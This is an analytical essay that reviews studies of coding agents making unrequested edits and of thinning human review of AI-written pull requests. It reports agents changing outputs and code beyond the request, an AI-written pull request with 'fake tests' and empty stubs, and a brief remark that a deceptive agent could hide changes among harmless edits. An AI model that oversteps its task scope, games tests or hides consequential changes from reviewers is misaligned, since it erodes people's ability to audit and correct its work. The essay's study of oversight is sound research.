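Reviewers don't spread their attention evenly. *Code Review Comprehension* (2025) describes expert reviewers using opportunistic strategies to understand and judge a change, rather than following a fixed procedure. Fregnan and colleagues cite eye-tracking research in which programmers looked longest at function calls.

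Uneven attention can raise or lower the chance of finding the defect. If the 60 unrequested lines are plain reformatting and each needs only a tenth of the normal attention, they count as six lines, and the chance rises from 39% to 79%. But if the defect is in the last file and that file gets half the average attention per line, the chance drops from 39% to 22%.

A reviewer can save effort on harmless lines only if they can tell which lines are harmless. This is easy when an agent has only changed the indentation, and tools that reorder or highlight code can help. It is harder when an agent has mixed routine tidying with a change to how often the program retries a payment, because a reviewer who skims the tidying may skim the payment change too.

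## How much do coding agents change beyond what was asked?

Judging whether an agent over-edited requires knowing how small the change could have been. Zhu and colleagues knew this for every task in their study because they had inserted the bugs themselves.

### Short functions with a known repair

They started with 400 Python problems from BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks with reference solutions and tests. They put one or two small errors into each solution, for example by replacing "<" with "<=" or shifting a list index by one, and kept only the versions that failed the tests. Half of the correct repairs change a single token, and none changes more than two lines.

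Their measure of over-editing is the excess edit distance:

excess = d(model output, buggy code) - d(correct repair, buggy code)

Here d is the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one version into the other, divided by the number of tokens in the longer version. Comments and formatting don't count.

Suppose a buggy function has 100 tokens and the correct repair replaces one of them. The distance between the repair and the buggy code is 1/100, or 0.01. A model makes the same replacement but also inserts 50 tokens that check the input. Its output is 150 tokens long and 51 edits away from the buggy code, so its distance is 51/150, or 0.34, and the excess over the correct repair is 0.33.

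An excess of zero means the model changed as much code as the correct repair did, though not necessarily the same code. Because d divides by the longer version, the excess cannot exceed 1. Doubling the length of a function gives an excess of about 0.5.

Zhu and colleagues tested 50 combinations of model and reasoning setting, and counted only repairs that passed the tests. The average excess was 0.195. The table below shows some of the models with reasoning switched on. Its last column, added here for illustration, converts each excess into the number of tokens a model would have to add to a 100-token function, on top of a one-token fix, to reach it.

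| Model | Average excess | Equivalent tokens added |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.06 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.07 | 8 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.10 | 11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.14 | 17 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.27 | 37 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.30 | 43 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.39 | 66 |
| GPT-5 | 0.44 | 79 |

The top and bottom rows are also the highest and lowest of all 50 combinations, so the heaviest editor had about seven times the excess of the lightest. Asking the models to keep as much of the original code as possible reduced the average excess but didn't bring it to zero.

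These additions are small in absolute terms. The functions average about ten lines, so 43 extra tokens come to roughly four lines, which a reviewer can read quickly. Over-editing becomes a serious burden only if the extra code grows with the size of the task, and results from ten-line functions can't show whether it does.

### What the extra code does

Zhu and colleagues collected 10,000 repairs from five models to find out what kinds of edits the models were adding. Of these, 8,195 passed the tests, and 530 of those had an excess of at least 0.5. GPT-5.5 drew up a list of categories and labelled each of the 530 repairs with one or more of them.

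| Kind of edit | Share of the 530 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive additions | 64.2% | Parsing and checking many kinds of input when one existing check needed correcting |
| Rewritten data flow | 63.2% | Replacing a simple count of fruit with new dictionaries and loops |
| Changed outputs or side effects | 34.7% | Saving measurements as a single list when the original wrote one record per line |
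| Added features | 23.6% | Giving a plot extra lines, a legend and a grid |

The exact shares depend on which models are in the sample. GPT-5.5 wrote 213 of the 530 repairs. Without those, the share with defensive additions falls to 53% and the share with rewritten data flow rises to 70%.

The most dangerous of these edits are probably those that change outputs, because other parts of a program may rely on the old outputs. A program that reads the measurements one line at a time would fail on the new file, even though the repaired function passes its own tests.

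These changes are also common in much smaller edits. GPT-5.5 labelled all 8,195 passing repairs and found changed outputs or side effects in 18% of those with an excess between 0 and 0.1. Across all edit sizes, about a fifth of passing repairs had such changes, and nearly nine in ten of the affected repairs were outside the heavily over-edited group. A reviewer who looked closely only at the bulkiest repairs would therefore miss most of the affected ones.

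That estimate is rough because it's hard to decide what counts as a changed output. Five models independently labelled a sample of 500 repairs, and their agreement on this category was 0.40, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their agreement on added features was 0.90.

### Human checks of the measure

Zhu and colleagues also asked three people with five to ten years of development experience to compare 100 pairs of patches. The patches in each pair repaired the same function and passed its tests, and the annotators didn't know which models had written them. When a majority preferred one patch as easier to review, they chose the one with the lower excess 94.8% of the time. When a majority preferred one as more faithful to the original code, they chose the one with the lower excess 96.9% of the time.

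This is good evidence that excess corresponds to what programmers dislike about large repairs. The annotators judged how easy each patch was to review but did not search for defects, so their judgments are not evidence about how effective review is. They knew the researchers, although hiding the models' names should have limited any bias.

A large excess could also come from a valid repair that differs from the known one. To check, one annotator reviewed 100 passing repairs with high excess and found unnecessary edits in 79 (82.3% of the clear cases), a valid alternative fix in 17, and no clear answer in 4. The measure therefore overstates over-editing somewhat, but most of the repairs it flags are over-edited.

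### Editing another model's code

Agents often work on code that a different model wrote. *CROCODIL* (Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this leads to larger edits. The researchers collected functions of 20 to 200 lines from pull requests to projects written in Rust. Five models each wrote their own versions of the original functions, and the researchers kept the versions that passed the tests. Every model then applied the pull request's change to every version, including its own.

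For each task, Zhong and colleagues rescaled the edit sizes so that the smallest of the five edits scored 0 and the largest scored 1. Because all five models edited the same version, code that needs more changes doesn't raise any one model's score. Qwen3.5 35B, for example, averaged 0.24 on its own code and between 0.27 and 0.38 on code written by the other models.

The four models with downloadable weights edited their own code less than other models' code in 14 of 16 comparisons, and 7 of these differences were statistically significant. Some of the additional edits were plainly unrequested, such as when Olmo3 7B renamed a variable from "tmp_dir" to "td" in a function that Qwen had written. The fifth model, Claude Haiku 4.5, showed little difference, averaging 0.32 on its own code and 0.27 to 0.33 on the other models' code.

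The comparison isn't entirely fair, since a model's own versions exist only for functions it wrote correctly, and those may also be easier for it to edit. The scores also include edits that failed the tests, and Olmo3 7B passed every test on fewer than a quarter of its tasks. All the models are small by current standards, and none of them edited code written by a person, so it's unclear how much the result applies to a leading agent working in an established codebase.

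### Fixes in whole repositories

For larger tasks, studies usually compare an agent's changes with a developer's. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 tasks based on real issues in Python projects. Each task comes with tests and the fix the project's developers adopted. *Refine After Generation* (Luo, Keung and colleagues, 2026) examined the successful patches of 28 systems on the benchmark's leaderboard in November 2025. All 28 changed more lines on average than the developers did, and the median system changed 122% more.

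Much of this gap comes from tests. The benchmark stores the developers' tests separately from their fixes, so an agent that adds a test appears to change more code than a developer who did the same. Some systems also left in scripts they had written to reproduce the bug. The system with the largest gap changed about 150 times as many lines as the developers, and 320 of its 341 successful patches contained test edits or such scripts. But tests and scripts can't explain the whole gap, because two systems, Trae and Lingxi, left none in their patches and still changed 98% and 82% more lines than the developers.

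*How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) studied 18 mostly newer models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, on the same benchmark. The median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers did, close to the earlier result. Without test files, the ratio was 1.09, and for code alone, without documentation or comments, it was 0.86. On the median task, the agent and the developer changed the same number of lines of code.

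Newer models may be more restrained, but the two studies also average differently. Suppose an agent changes 10 lines on one task where a developer changed 2, and 90 lines on another where the developer changed 100. Luo and colleagues average the ratios for each task, which would make the agent's changes almost three times as large as the developer's. For code, Goel and colleagues divide the agent's total by the developer's, which would make the agent's changes slightly smaller.

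A patch can be as short as the developer's and still contain unneeded edits. To find these edits, Goel and colleagues split each patch into blocks of adjacent changed lines, undid one block at a time, and reran the task's tests. They counted a block as unneeded if the tests still passed. By this rule, an average of 11% of the blocks in an agent's patch were unneeded, compared with 14% in a developer's. The agents' share ranged by model from 5% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 24% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

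A block may handle a case that the tests don't cover, so we can't conclude that agents over-edit less than people. The researchers had GPT-6.1 Sol write scripts to compare each program's behaviour with and without the supposedly unneeded blocks, and found that 89% of the agents' blocks changed what the program did. The table below shows how the comparison with developers depends on what counts as needed.

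| A code block counts as needed if | Agents | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| The tests fail without it | 88.7% | 86.4% |
| The tests fail without it, or it makes the program behave as the developer's patch does | 92.5% | 97.0% |
| The tests fail without it, or it changes the program's behaviour at all | 97.8% | 97.0% |

Agents look worse than developers only under the rule that uses the developer's patch as the standard. That rule favours developers, because any block of theirs that changes behaviour automatically agrees with their own patch. But the most lenient rule accepts every unrequested edit that changes behaviour, and reviewers most need to know about those edits.

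Reviewers would learn more from how often agents changed behaviour in ways the developer's patch did not. The scripts found 1,586 blocks, about one for every four successful patches, where removing the agent's edit made the program behave like the developer's version. Some of these edits may be improvements the developer didn't think of, but a reviewer would have to consider each one.

The method can also miss the kind of over-editing that Zhu and colleagues measured. If a model rewrites 60 adjacent lines to correct one of them, the rewrite is a single block. Undoing it brings the bug back, so all 60 lines count as needed. For the same reason, any patch with only one code block gets a perfect score, and half of the developers' patches have only one. In patches with at least two code blocks, about a quarter of the blocks counted as unneeded under the test-based rule, for both agents and developers.

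Goel and colleagues also used DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 longer tasks in five programming languages, most of which involve building a feature. Patches there had about six times as many blocks, and roughly a fifth of the code blocks were unneeded in both agents' and developers' patches. So the amount of unneeded code seems to grow with the task, although weaker tests could account for some of the higher share.

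Whether added tests count as over-editing is partly a matter of taste. They add to what someone has to read, but many reviewers would welcome them because, on SWE-bench Verified, the agents' tests caught 68% of the small bugs that the researchers planted in the patched code.

### Pull requests on GitHub

Agents and developers get the same tasks in benchmarks but not in ordinary work. Agarwal and colleagues note that studies of real pull requests differ even on whether agents' changes are larger or smaller than people's.

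*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found that people's pull requests are larger than agents'. In a randomly chosen pair, the person's pull request would touch more files than the agent's about 72% of the time, counting ties as half. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared 2,275 merged pull requests by agents with 2,275 by people, all from popular Python projects, and found no overall difference in the number of lines changed.

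The agents behind that overall result differed widely. In the same kind of random comparison, a pull request by Anthropic's Claude Code changed more lines than a person's 64% of the time, and one by Cognition's Devin did so 63% of the time. The figure was 41% for GitHub Copilot and close to 50% for Cursor and OpenAI's Codex.

A pooled average therefore depends heavily on which agents are in the sample. Codex wrote 64% of the agent pull requests that Mazloomzadeh and colleagues collected, and Claude Code wrote 2%. The imbalance comes from AIDev, the dataset they used, so an average over all its agent pull requests mostly describes Codex. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) used a version with 33,596 agent pull requests, of which 21,799 were from Codex and 459 from Claude Code.

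The mix of agents also depends on which projects are included. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025), which describes an early version of AIDev, reports about 17 times as many pull requests from Codex as from Devin. In the later selection of 33,596 pull requests, which leaves out less popular projects, the ratio is under five.

Counting only merged pull requests leaves out many of the largest changes. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a finding by Ehsani and colleagues that projects merge larger agent changes less often. The effect could be large for Devin, because projects rejected 843 of its 1,355 pull requests in the data that Mazloomzadeh and colleagues collected. Devin's merged pull requests were larger than people's, and its pull requests as a whole may have been larger still.

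Even with a perfect sample, comparing the sizes of agents' and people's pull requests would not measure over-editing, because agents and people do different work. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that developers use agents mostly for repetitive, well-defined jobs such as documentation, tests and updates to outside libraries. Suppose an agent's typical task needs 20 lines and the agent changes 40, while a person's typical task needs 80 lines and the person changes 88. The agent's pull request would be less than half the size of the person's, even though half of the agent's changes were unnecessary.

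## How closely do people review AI-written changes?

Small changes help oversight only if people still read what agents write. The most detailed evidence comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of a company that set out to double its output with AI. It followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

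### A company that doubled its output

The mid-sized company sells software to other businesses. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year, and the company did not limit how much AI its developers could use. The average active developer opened 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. By then, about 90% of pull requests had the company's "created by AI" label.

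The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The share with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a substantive review fell from about 39% to 21%. Over the same period, the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to 84%.

People did more reviewing, even though these percentages might suggest they did less. The table below gives a rough calculation for every 100 pull requests the company used to handle.

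| Most thorough human review | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Substantive review | 39 | 65 |
| Silent approval | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

Substantive reviews went up by about two thirds, slightly more than the number of reviewers did. Almost all of the extra pull requests got a silent approval or no human review, and the number with no human review grew about ninefold. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled.

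It seems unlikely that reviewers read every change as closely as before, because they had about twice as many to read and the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61 over the same period. Some of those silent approvals may still have followed a careful reading, and an AI tool might have already raised the obvious problems, leaving the reviewer with less to say.

The median AI-authored change was 66 lines, against 41 for the rest. He and colleagues also compared AI-authored and other pull requests by the same developer in the same month, adjusting for size. The AI-authored ones took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging or closing, and they received about 9% more human comments. They were no less likely to get a human review. This suggests that review became thinner for all changes as the volume grew, rather than for AI-authored ones in particular.

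The extra 20% is elapsed time, so it includes waiting and may not mean that anyone read for longer. AI-authored changes did not go through more rounds of review, so extra rework is an unlikely cause. Queues were a problem across the company. Among merged pull requests with a substantive review, the slowest tenth used to take more than about 63 hours from first commit to merging. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. Overall merging times recovered sooner because more changes bypassed substantive review.

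This is one company that pushed unusually hard for AI use. The review figures are simple trends over time, so other changes at the company could have contributed to them.

### What reverts fail to capture

Reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones, declined slightly as a share of all pull requests at the company. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that it can't rule out slower or less visible harm.

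A revert happens only when someone notices a problem, traces it to a particular change, and decides to undo that change instead of patching it. A security hole that nobody has exploited does not lead to a revert, and neither does working code that has become harder to maintain. An unrequested edit to a rarely used setting could go unnoticed for months, and by then other code may depend on the change that included it, which makes a patch easier than a revert.

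Reverts can also become a smaller share of pull requests while their number rises. He and colleagues estimate that, at April 2026 levels of AI use, reverts per developer had grown 1.4 times and all pull requests 1.8 times.

They also found that AI-authored pull requests were about six percentage points less likely to be reverts. This only means that developers rarely labelled a revert as AI-authored. It doesn't measure how often they had to undo AI-written code.

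Bug fixes might reveal problems that reverts miss, and by the same estimate bug-fix pull requests per developer had grown 2.6 times. The study had no data from the company's issue tracker, so there was no way to tell whether developers were fixing old bugs or new ones in AI-written code. AI tools also write more uniform pull request titles than people do, which makes their bug fixes easier to count.

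The researchers also looked at what developers did in the week after merging a change. After an AI-authored change, they were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there, so they may just have been busier. The test would miss a bug that a colleague fixed or one that took a month to appear. It is also imprecise because it counts any bug fix, related or not, and developers opened one within a week after merging nearly half of all changes.

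### Open-source projects

In open-source projects, by contrast, human review of agents' work seems to have become more common. Agarwal and colleagues collected pull requests from 2,860 GitHub projects that received work from both agents and people. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged agent pull requests had no human review. By February 2026, that share had fallen to about 12%, slightly below the share for people's pull requests, which had held steady at about 14%.

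Projects that merged some changes without review seemed to choose which ones. They left 69% of agents' test changes unreviewed, compared with 41% of refactorings and 25% of bug fixes. Leaving test changes unreviewed is understandable, but doing so with refactorings is more worrying, because someone has to check that the program still behaves as it did.

Agarwal and colleagues contrast their trend with *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), which found that reviewers became more lenient. The study examined 11,429 reviews by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests, mostly in the first seven months of 2025. From the first tenth of each person's reviews to the last tenth, the average approval rate rose from 28% to 42%, and the average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval rates for human-written pull requests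 in the same projects fell over those months, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

Yu and colleagues think reviewers got into the habit of approving. They argue that people who had merely learned to trust agents would approve more often but inspect the code as closely as before. However, the number of comments doesn't measure how closely reviewers inspect code. If agents' code improved during 2025, reviewers would have found less to object to, so they would have approved more and commented less without becoming careless. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and they had no measure of code quality. They did find that approval tracked a reviewer's own experience more closely than it tracked the calendar date, which is some evidence against this explanation.

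The two studies can both be right, because one measures how many pull requests get any human review and the other measures how reviewers behave during review. Reviewers on a project could look at more of its agents' work while giving each change less attention. The study periods also overlap by only a few months, since agent pull requests were rare in Agarwal and colleagues' data before May 2025.

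### Who counts as a reviewer?

Suppose a developer prompts an agent, reads the resulting pull request and merges it. The developer is an independent reviewer if we treat the agent as the author, but an author checking their own work if we treat the agent as just a tool. Agarwal and colleagues' data support opposite conclusions depending on this choice. The table below shows who took part in reviewing the average project's merged pull requests over the whole period.

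| People involved in the review | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the person who ran the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

For people's pull requests, the last two rows count as independent review and total 48%. The rate for agents' pull requests is well above that, at 65.5%, if the person who ran the agent counts as independent, but only about half the human rate, at 25.4%, if that person counts as the author.

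The person who wrote the request is best placed to notice an edit they didn't ask for. But they may want the task finished, and they may share the agent's misunderstanding of how the rest of the program works. A second reviewer is clearly better for spreading knowledge through a team.

AI reviewers create a similar problem. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) compared 9,616 pull requests by agents with 5,574 by people from the same set of projects. It found that 71% of agents' pull requests and 65% of people's had a review of some kind, but only 30% and 31% had one involving a person.

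Even then, some of the human activity was not evaluation. About a quarter of people's comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a failing check, compared with under 2% on people's pull requests. Without these and other commands to automated tools, there were 43 human comments for every 100 pull requests by agents and 74 for every 100 pull requests by people. These counts still overstate review, because they include comments such as "thanks" and "LGTM". Depending on what is counted, agents' work can appear to get more review than people's, about the same amount, or less.

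### Why review might become shallower

Agarwal and colleagues built their theory of review partly because they could not explain such conflicting results. They used language models to sort 3,100 posts and threads into themes, then worked out the causal claims by hand. The theory is therefore a set of hypotheses drawn from practitioners' opinions. Some of the posts promote products, and AI may have written others.

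One reason to expect less careful review is that agents can multiply the code each developer produces, while the number of reviewers grows only as fast as the team. Practitioners say that overloaded reviewers start to skim and become less willing to do the job well.

AI-written code tends to be tidy and conventional, and one practitioner warned that "polish can lower the reviewer's guard". Reviewers may take neatness as a sign of care and approve the change sooner, even though neat code can have equally serious defects.

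The theory's other main concern is missing rationale. A reviewer may have nobody to ask what an agent's code is for, and so has to work out its purpose before judging whether the code achieves it. Practitioners report that this is slow and draining, and that even a careful reviewer can get it wrong. Unrequested edits are an extreme case, because the request doesn't explain them either.

These effects could reinforce each other. A team that reviews its code superficially understands it less well, which makes the next change harder to review. The theory also includes an opposing effect, in which reviewers who distrust AI-written code read it more closely.

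The part about volume fits what happened at He and colleagues' company, where silent approvals increased with the load. The part about polish has less support. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, most said they started with less trust in AI-authored pull requests and paid more attention to their size. Those answers suggest suspicion is common, though people who distrust AI in general might still relax when a particular diff looks professional.

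### Size as a predictor of review effort

Paying attention to size is reasonable because the size of an agent's pull request predicts fairly well how much discussion it will cause. In *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026) analysed 33,707 agent pull requests from GitHub and found a correlation of about 0.6 between size and review effort, which they measured by counting reviews and comments. They then tried to predict, when an agent submitted a pull request, whether it would be among the 20% needing the most effort.

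Given one of these demanding pull requests and one other, a model using only the number of changed lines could pick out the demanding one 93% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding details such as file types and description length raised the 93% to 96%. If a project could closely review only a fifth of its agent pull requests, using the fuller model to choose them would catch 69% of the demanding ones.

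The models were less accurate on projects they were not trained on. The model that used only size was correct 65% of the time on these projects, and the fuller model was correct 83% of the time. This suggests that a size limit taken from one project may work poorly in another.

The measure of effort also has a serious gap, because it counts a 2,000-line change that somebody approves without reading as almost no effort. So the model predicts how much people will say about a change, which may be very different from how much work a proper review would take.

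Twenty-eight percent of agents' pull requests were merged within a minute, and the median size of these was 68 lines. At Smart Bear's recommended 400 lines an hour, reading 68 lines takes about ten minutes. Some developers may have read the diff in the agent's own interface before opening the pull request. Otherwise, nobody can have reviewed these changes properly before they were merged.

### Who bears the cost?

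An agent makes a large change easy to write but does much less to make it easier to review. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, most of whom had reviewed at least ten AI-authored pull requests. Of those surveyed, 78% had seen the number of pull requests needing review increase since AI-authored ones became common. One respondent complained of changes that save the author ten minutes but take up an hour of the reviewer's time.

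The researchers call this kind of burden "reviewability debt". It builds up when a pull request looks complete but its submitter hasn't explained it, tested it properly or taken responsibility for maintaining it. The reviewer then has to do that work or reject the change. Among respondents, 51% said they were likely to postpone or skip a very large AI-authored pull request that its submitter hadn't divided into clear parts, and 65% said the same of one with a vague or generic AI-written description.

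The survey also asked whether respondents would accept various changes without further explanation if automated tests passed. For a refactoring described as leaving behaviour unchanged, 52% said they probably would if a person had written it, but only 20% if an AI had. This was the largest gap among the eight kinds of change surveyed. The question about AI always came second and mentioned explanations from a human, so the true effect of AI authorship is probably smaller. Still, the result is relevant to over-editing, because an agent that rewrites working code during a bug fix is in effect submitting a refactoring that is supposed to leave behaviour unchanged.

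Only 19% of Rahman, Alam and colleagues' respondents said they applied the same entry criteria to AI-authored changes as to others. This is hard to reconcile with the rise in silent approvals at He and colleagues' company. One possible reason is that many of the respondents were recruited through open-source projects, where maintainers are free to leave a pull request unread. Employees have less freedom to do so when the company has set a public target for merged pull requests. Respondents may also have described themselves as stricter than they are.

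### When maintainers refuse

A discussion on the Julia programming language's forum, *AI-generated enhancements and examples for StaticCompiler.jl*, records one such refusal. A contributor had submitted an AI-written pull request of roughly 20,000 lines to StaticCompiler.jl, a package that turns Julia code into standalone programs. The maintainer who closed it called it "slop" and objected to its "fake tests". The contributor conceded that they had forgotten to finish by asking the AI whether it had taken shortcuts or left any tests as empty stubs. The maintainer invited the contributor to try again with separate pull requests that each did one thing, but asked them to review and understand the code first.

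Another developer in the same discussion said they would refuse a change of that size to one of their own packages because they wouldn't have the time or mental capacity to review it, could no longer maintain the package afterwards, and would not lend their credibility to code whose contents they didn't know. The last two reasons would apply even if the code had no defects.

The contributor had recently tried something similar with OCaml, another programming language, submitting AI-written support for debugging programs on a Mac. According to besthub.dev's *Why OCaml Maintainers Rejected a 13,000‑Line AI‑Generated Pull Request*, a maintainer closed the pull request partly because the project had too few reviewers for a change of that length. He also cited the lack of prior design discussion, unclear copyright and competing work under way, so he might have rejected a smaller diff too.

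Dividing it up would also have been difficult. The contributor argued that debugging support can't be added in pieces because it is useless until all of it works. In *Native debugging for macOS (written by Claude, mostly)*, a discussion on the OCaml forum, a developer familiar with the competing work agreed that its diff would also be large and said that getting it into OCaml would take time. The contributor had found that projects generally wanted a thorough discussion before anyone submitted code, and considered this incompatible with the most efficient way of using AI. The contributor decided instead to have an AI write a new compiler of their own, so they wouldn't have to bother anyone else with their contributions.

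## Do unrequested edits make an agent's work harder to audit?

Unrequested edits add lines, so they should make an agent's work harder to audit for the same reasons that any large change is hard to review. A more specific argument concerns what a reviewer can compare those lines with. The table below lists the steps in this argument and how well the evidence supports each one.

| Step | Support |
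|---|---|
| Reviewers have limited attention. | Shown by experiment |
| The request tells a reviewer what the requested edits should do, but gives no such standard for the others. | Inferred |
| Unrequested edits therefore take up attention and need a justification of their own. | Inferred, though an experiment shows that similar edits take time |
| A consequential edit is easier to overlook among harmless ones. | Merely plausible |
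| Tests may not catch a mistake in an unrequested edit. | Shown by experiment |
| People therefore lose some of their ability to audit the agent's work. | Inferred |

The first step of the argument requires only that reviewers' attention grow more slowly than the size of the change. Participants in the jEdit experiment spent longer on larger changes, but not in proportion to their length.

### Judging an edit that nobody asked for

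Suppose someone asks an agent to sort a report by surname, and the agent also makes the report leave out customers who have no address on file. A reviewer can check the sorting code against the request, but the request gives no basis for checking the other change. The extra lines may be easy to read, but it's hard to decide whether they are right, because the reviewer has to find out why the report included those customers, who relies on seeing them, and whether anyone would want the new behaviour.

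Requests often leave out edits that turn out to be necessary, so a reviewer who avoided this work by rejecting every edit the request doesn't mention would reject some necessary ones. *Adversarial Review* (2026), which tests a system of AI agents that criticise one another's work, gives an example from Astropy, a Python library for astronomy. The task was to add an option for extra header rows when writing tables in a particular text format. Without the critics, the agent solved it with a 24-line patch that passed the hidden tests.

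With the critics, the agent wrote 32 lines and failed the tests. It also removed a variable that set where the table's data begins, and added a method for reading tables. It added the method after one critic asked what would happen if a user read a table separately, and no other agent dismissed the question as out of scope. The paper treats both edits as scope creep, but Astropy's developers also removed that variable and added a reading method in their own fix. The agent may simply have made these edits badly, and a reviewer could not have told from the request alone whether they belonged in the patch.

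Reviewers report having to ask about unrequested additions. One developer Newman and colleagues interviewed said that language models tend to add things nobody will need, and that a reviewer can't tell whether the author intended them. This developer often comments "do we mean to do that?", and the answer is often no. In the survey, 56% of respondents said they now spend more effort checking that a pull request addresses the right problem, while 15% disagreed. Asked about pull request authors who couldn't explain or justify a change, 49% said they had become more common and 26% said less common.

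On the other hand, 31% of respondents said they lacked the reasoning they needed for an effective review more often than before, while 33% said this happened less often. Perhaps reviewers can usually get a justification if they put in the effort. The questions were about AI-assisted changes in general, so unrequested edits may account for only part of the extra work.

### A randomized trial at Meta

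No published experiment seems to have given two groups of reviewers the same requested change with the same planted defect and added unrequested edits for only one group. The closest evidence is a randomized trial at Meta, reported in *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2025). It tested a tool that used GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, to write patches addressing reviewers' comments. The tool displayed each patch that passed automatic checks below the comment it addressed.

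The first trial ran for five weeks in late 2024 and compared reviews with and without the tool. Reviewers took longer with it, so the team changed the display for a second trial. Authors still saw the patches, but the tool collapsed them for reviewers, who could open them.

| Increase compared with no AI patches | Patches shown to reviewers | Patches collapsed for reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Time waiting for or under review | 5.5% | 0.4% |
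| Time reviewers spent viewing the change | 6.7% | 1.2% |
| Total time from publication to closing | 3.0% | 0.3% |

Only the first two increases in the first trial were statistically significant. (The paper's text also gives 5.5% for viewing time, but its results table gives 6.7%.) Reviews took longer when the tool displayed more patches, even if reviewers looked at them without accepting or rejecting any. Engineers said they felt compelled to check the AI's patches before approving a change. Collapsing the patches barely changed how often authors used them.

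This is good evidence that extra AI-written code takes up reviewers' time even when checking it isn't their job. Unrequested edits may take even more time, because the reviewer also has to work out what they are for. Each patch here answered the reviewer's own comment, so the reviewer already knew its purpose.

Meta's solution would not work for unrequested edits, though. A suggested patch does nothing until the author applies it, so a reviewer can safely leave it closed. But an unrequested edit is already in the pull request and takes effect when someone merges it, so collapsing the edit would save time only if the reviewer left it unchecked.

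The trial also measured time rather than defects. If reviewers spend enough extra time to cover the extra code, unrequested edits only slow the review. The jEdit results suggest that reviewers don't, but those changes differed in more than length. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* offers some evidence that mixing changes doesn't make reviewers miss defects. Its 28 participants found no more defects when the researchers separated a refactoring from a new feature, though an experiment that small could easily miss a moderate effect. Splitting a change also leaves reviewers the same amount of code to read, while avoiding unrequested edits would reduce it.

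A direct test could adapt the experiment by Fregnan and colleagues, who varied only the position of the planted defects. Researchers could show all participants the same fix with the same planted defect, and add unrequested edits for half of them. Planting a second defect in the unrequested edits would show how carefully participants check those edits.

### Finding the edit that matters

Suppose an agent makes 12 unrequested edits, one of which could cause serious harm, and the reviewer has time to investigate three. If all 12 look equally innocent, the chance of investigating the harmful one is 25%. If the agent had made only four unrequested edits, including the harmful one, the chance would be 75%. Reviewers can do better than this if harmful edits look suspicious, so this step of the argument is only plausible.

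Reviewers had few clues about which edits were unneeded in the patches that Goel and colleagues studied. Debugging leftovers such as print statements would be easy to recognise, but they made up only about 4% of the unneeded code blocks. The agents wrote 83% of the blocks while making the fix itself. More than half were inside functions that the developer's own fix also changed, so a reviewer could not find them just by looking for edits in unexpected places.

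Some indirect evidence comes from Chromium OS, an open-source operating system led by Google. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) found that reviewers were more likely to miss a security defect when the change affected several directories. Such changes may be harder to review for other reasons, so this doesn't show that the surrounding edits hid the defect. Reviewers were also more likely to catch a security defect when the change was labelled as a bug fix, perhaps because they reviewed bug fixes more cautiously, and that caution might extend to unrequested edits within the fix.

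Tests are less likely to catch bugs in these edits. Goel and colleagues planted small bugs in code that agents had written for SWE-bench Verified tasks. The benchmark's tests caught 83% of the bugs in needed code but only 31% of those in unneeded code. This gap is partly due to the definition, because code counts as unneeded if those same tests pass without it. However, the tests that the agents added, which played no part in the definition, caught 73% and 31%. Some of the bugs may have been harmless, since some of the unneeded code had no detectable effect on the program.

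Having the same agent write more tests wouldn't fully solve the problem. If the agent wrongly decides that a report should leave out customers with no address, it may also write a test to confirm that they are left out. The test passes because the code does what the agent intended, even if nobody wanted that. Among patches with both test edits and unneeded code, 38% of the test edits referred to names that appeared only in the unneeded code.

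None of this assumes that an agent is trying to mislead anyone, although one that was could take advantage of the same weakness.

### Useful cleanup

One objection to barring unrequested edits is that many of them improve the code. Somebody has to rename confusing variables and delete dead code, and an agent already working on a file can do it with little extra effort. Developers also mix cleanup with other work, so it may seem unfair to hold agents to a stricter rule.

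The usual reply is that the agent can put the cleanup in a separate pull request. A reviewer can then check the cleanup against its stated purpose, and the team can accept the fix without it. Reviewers had reasons to want this separation before coding agents existed. *Refactoring Practices in the Context of Modern Code Review* (2021) reports a survey at Xerox in which one participant called mixing refactoring with bug fixes a bad practice.

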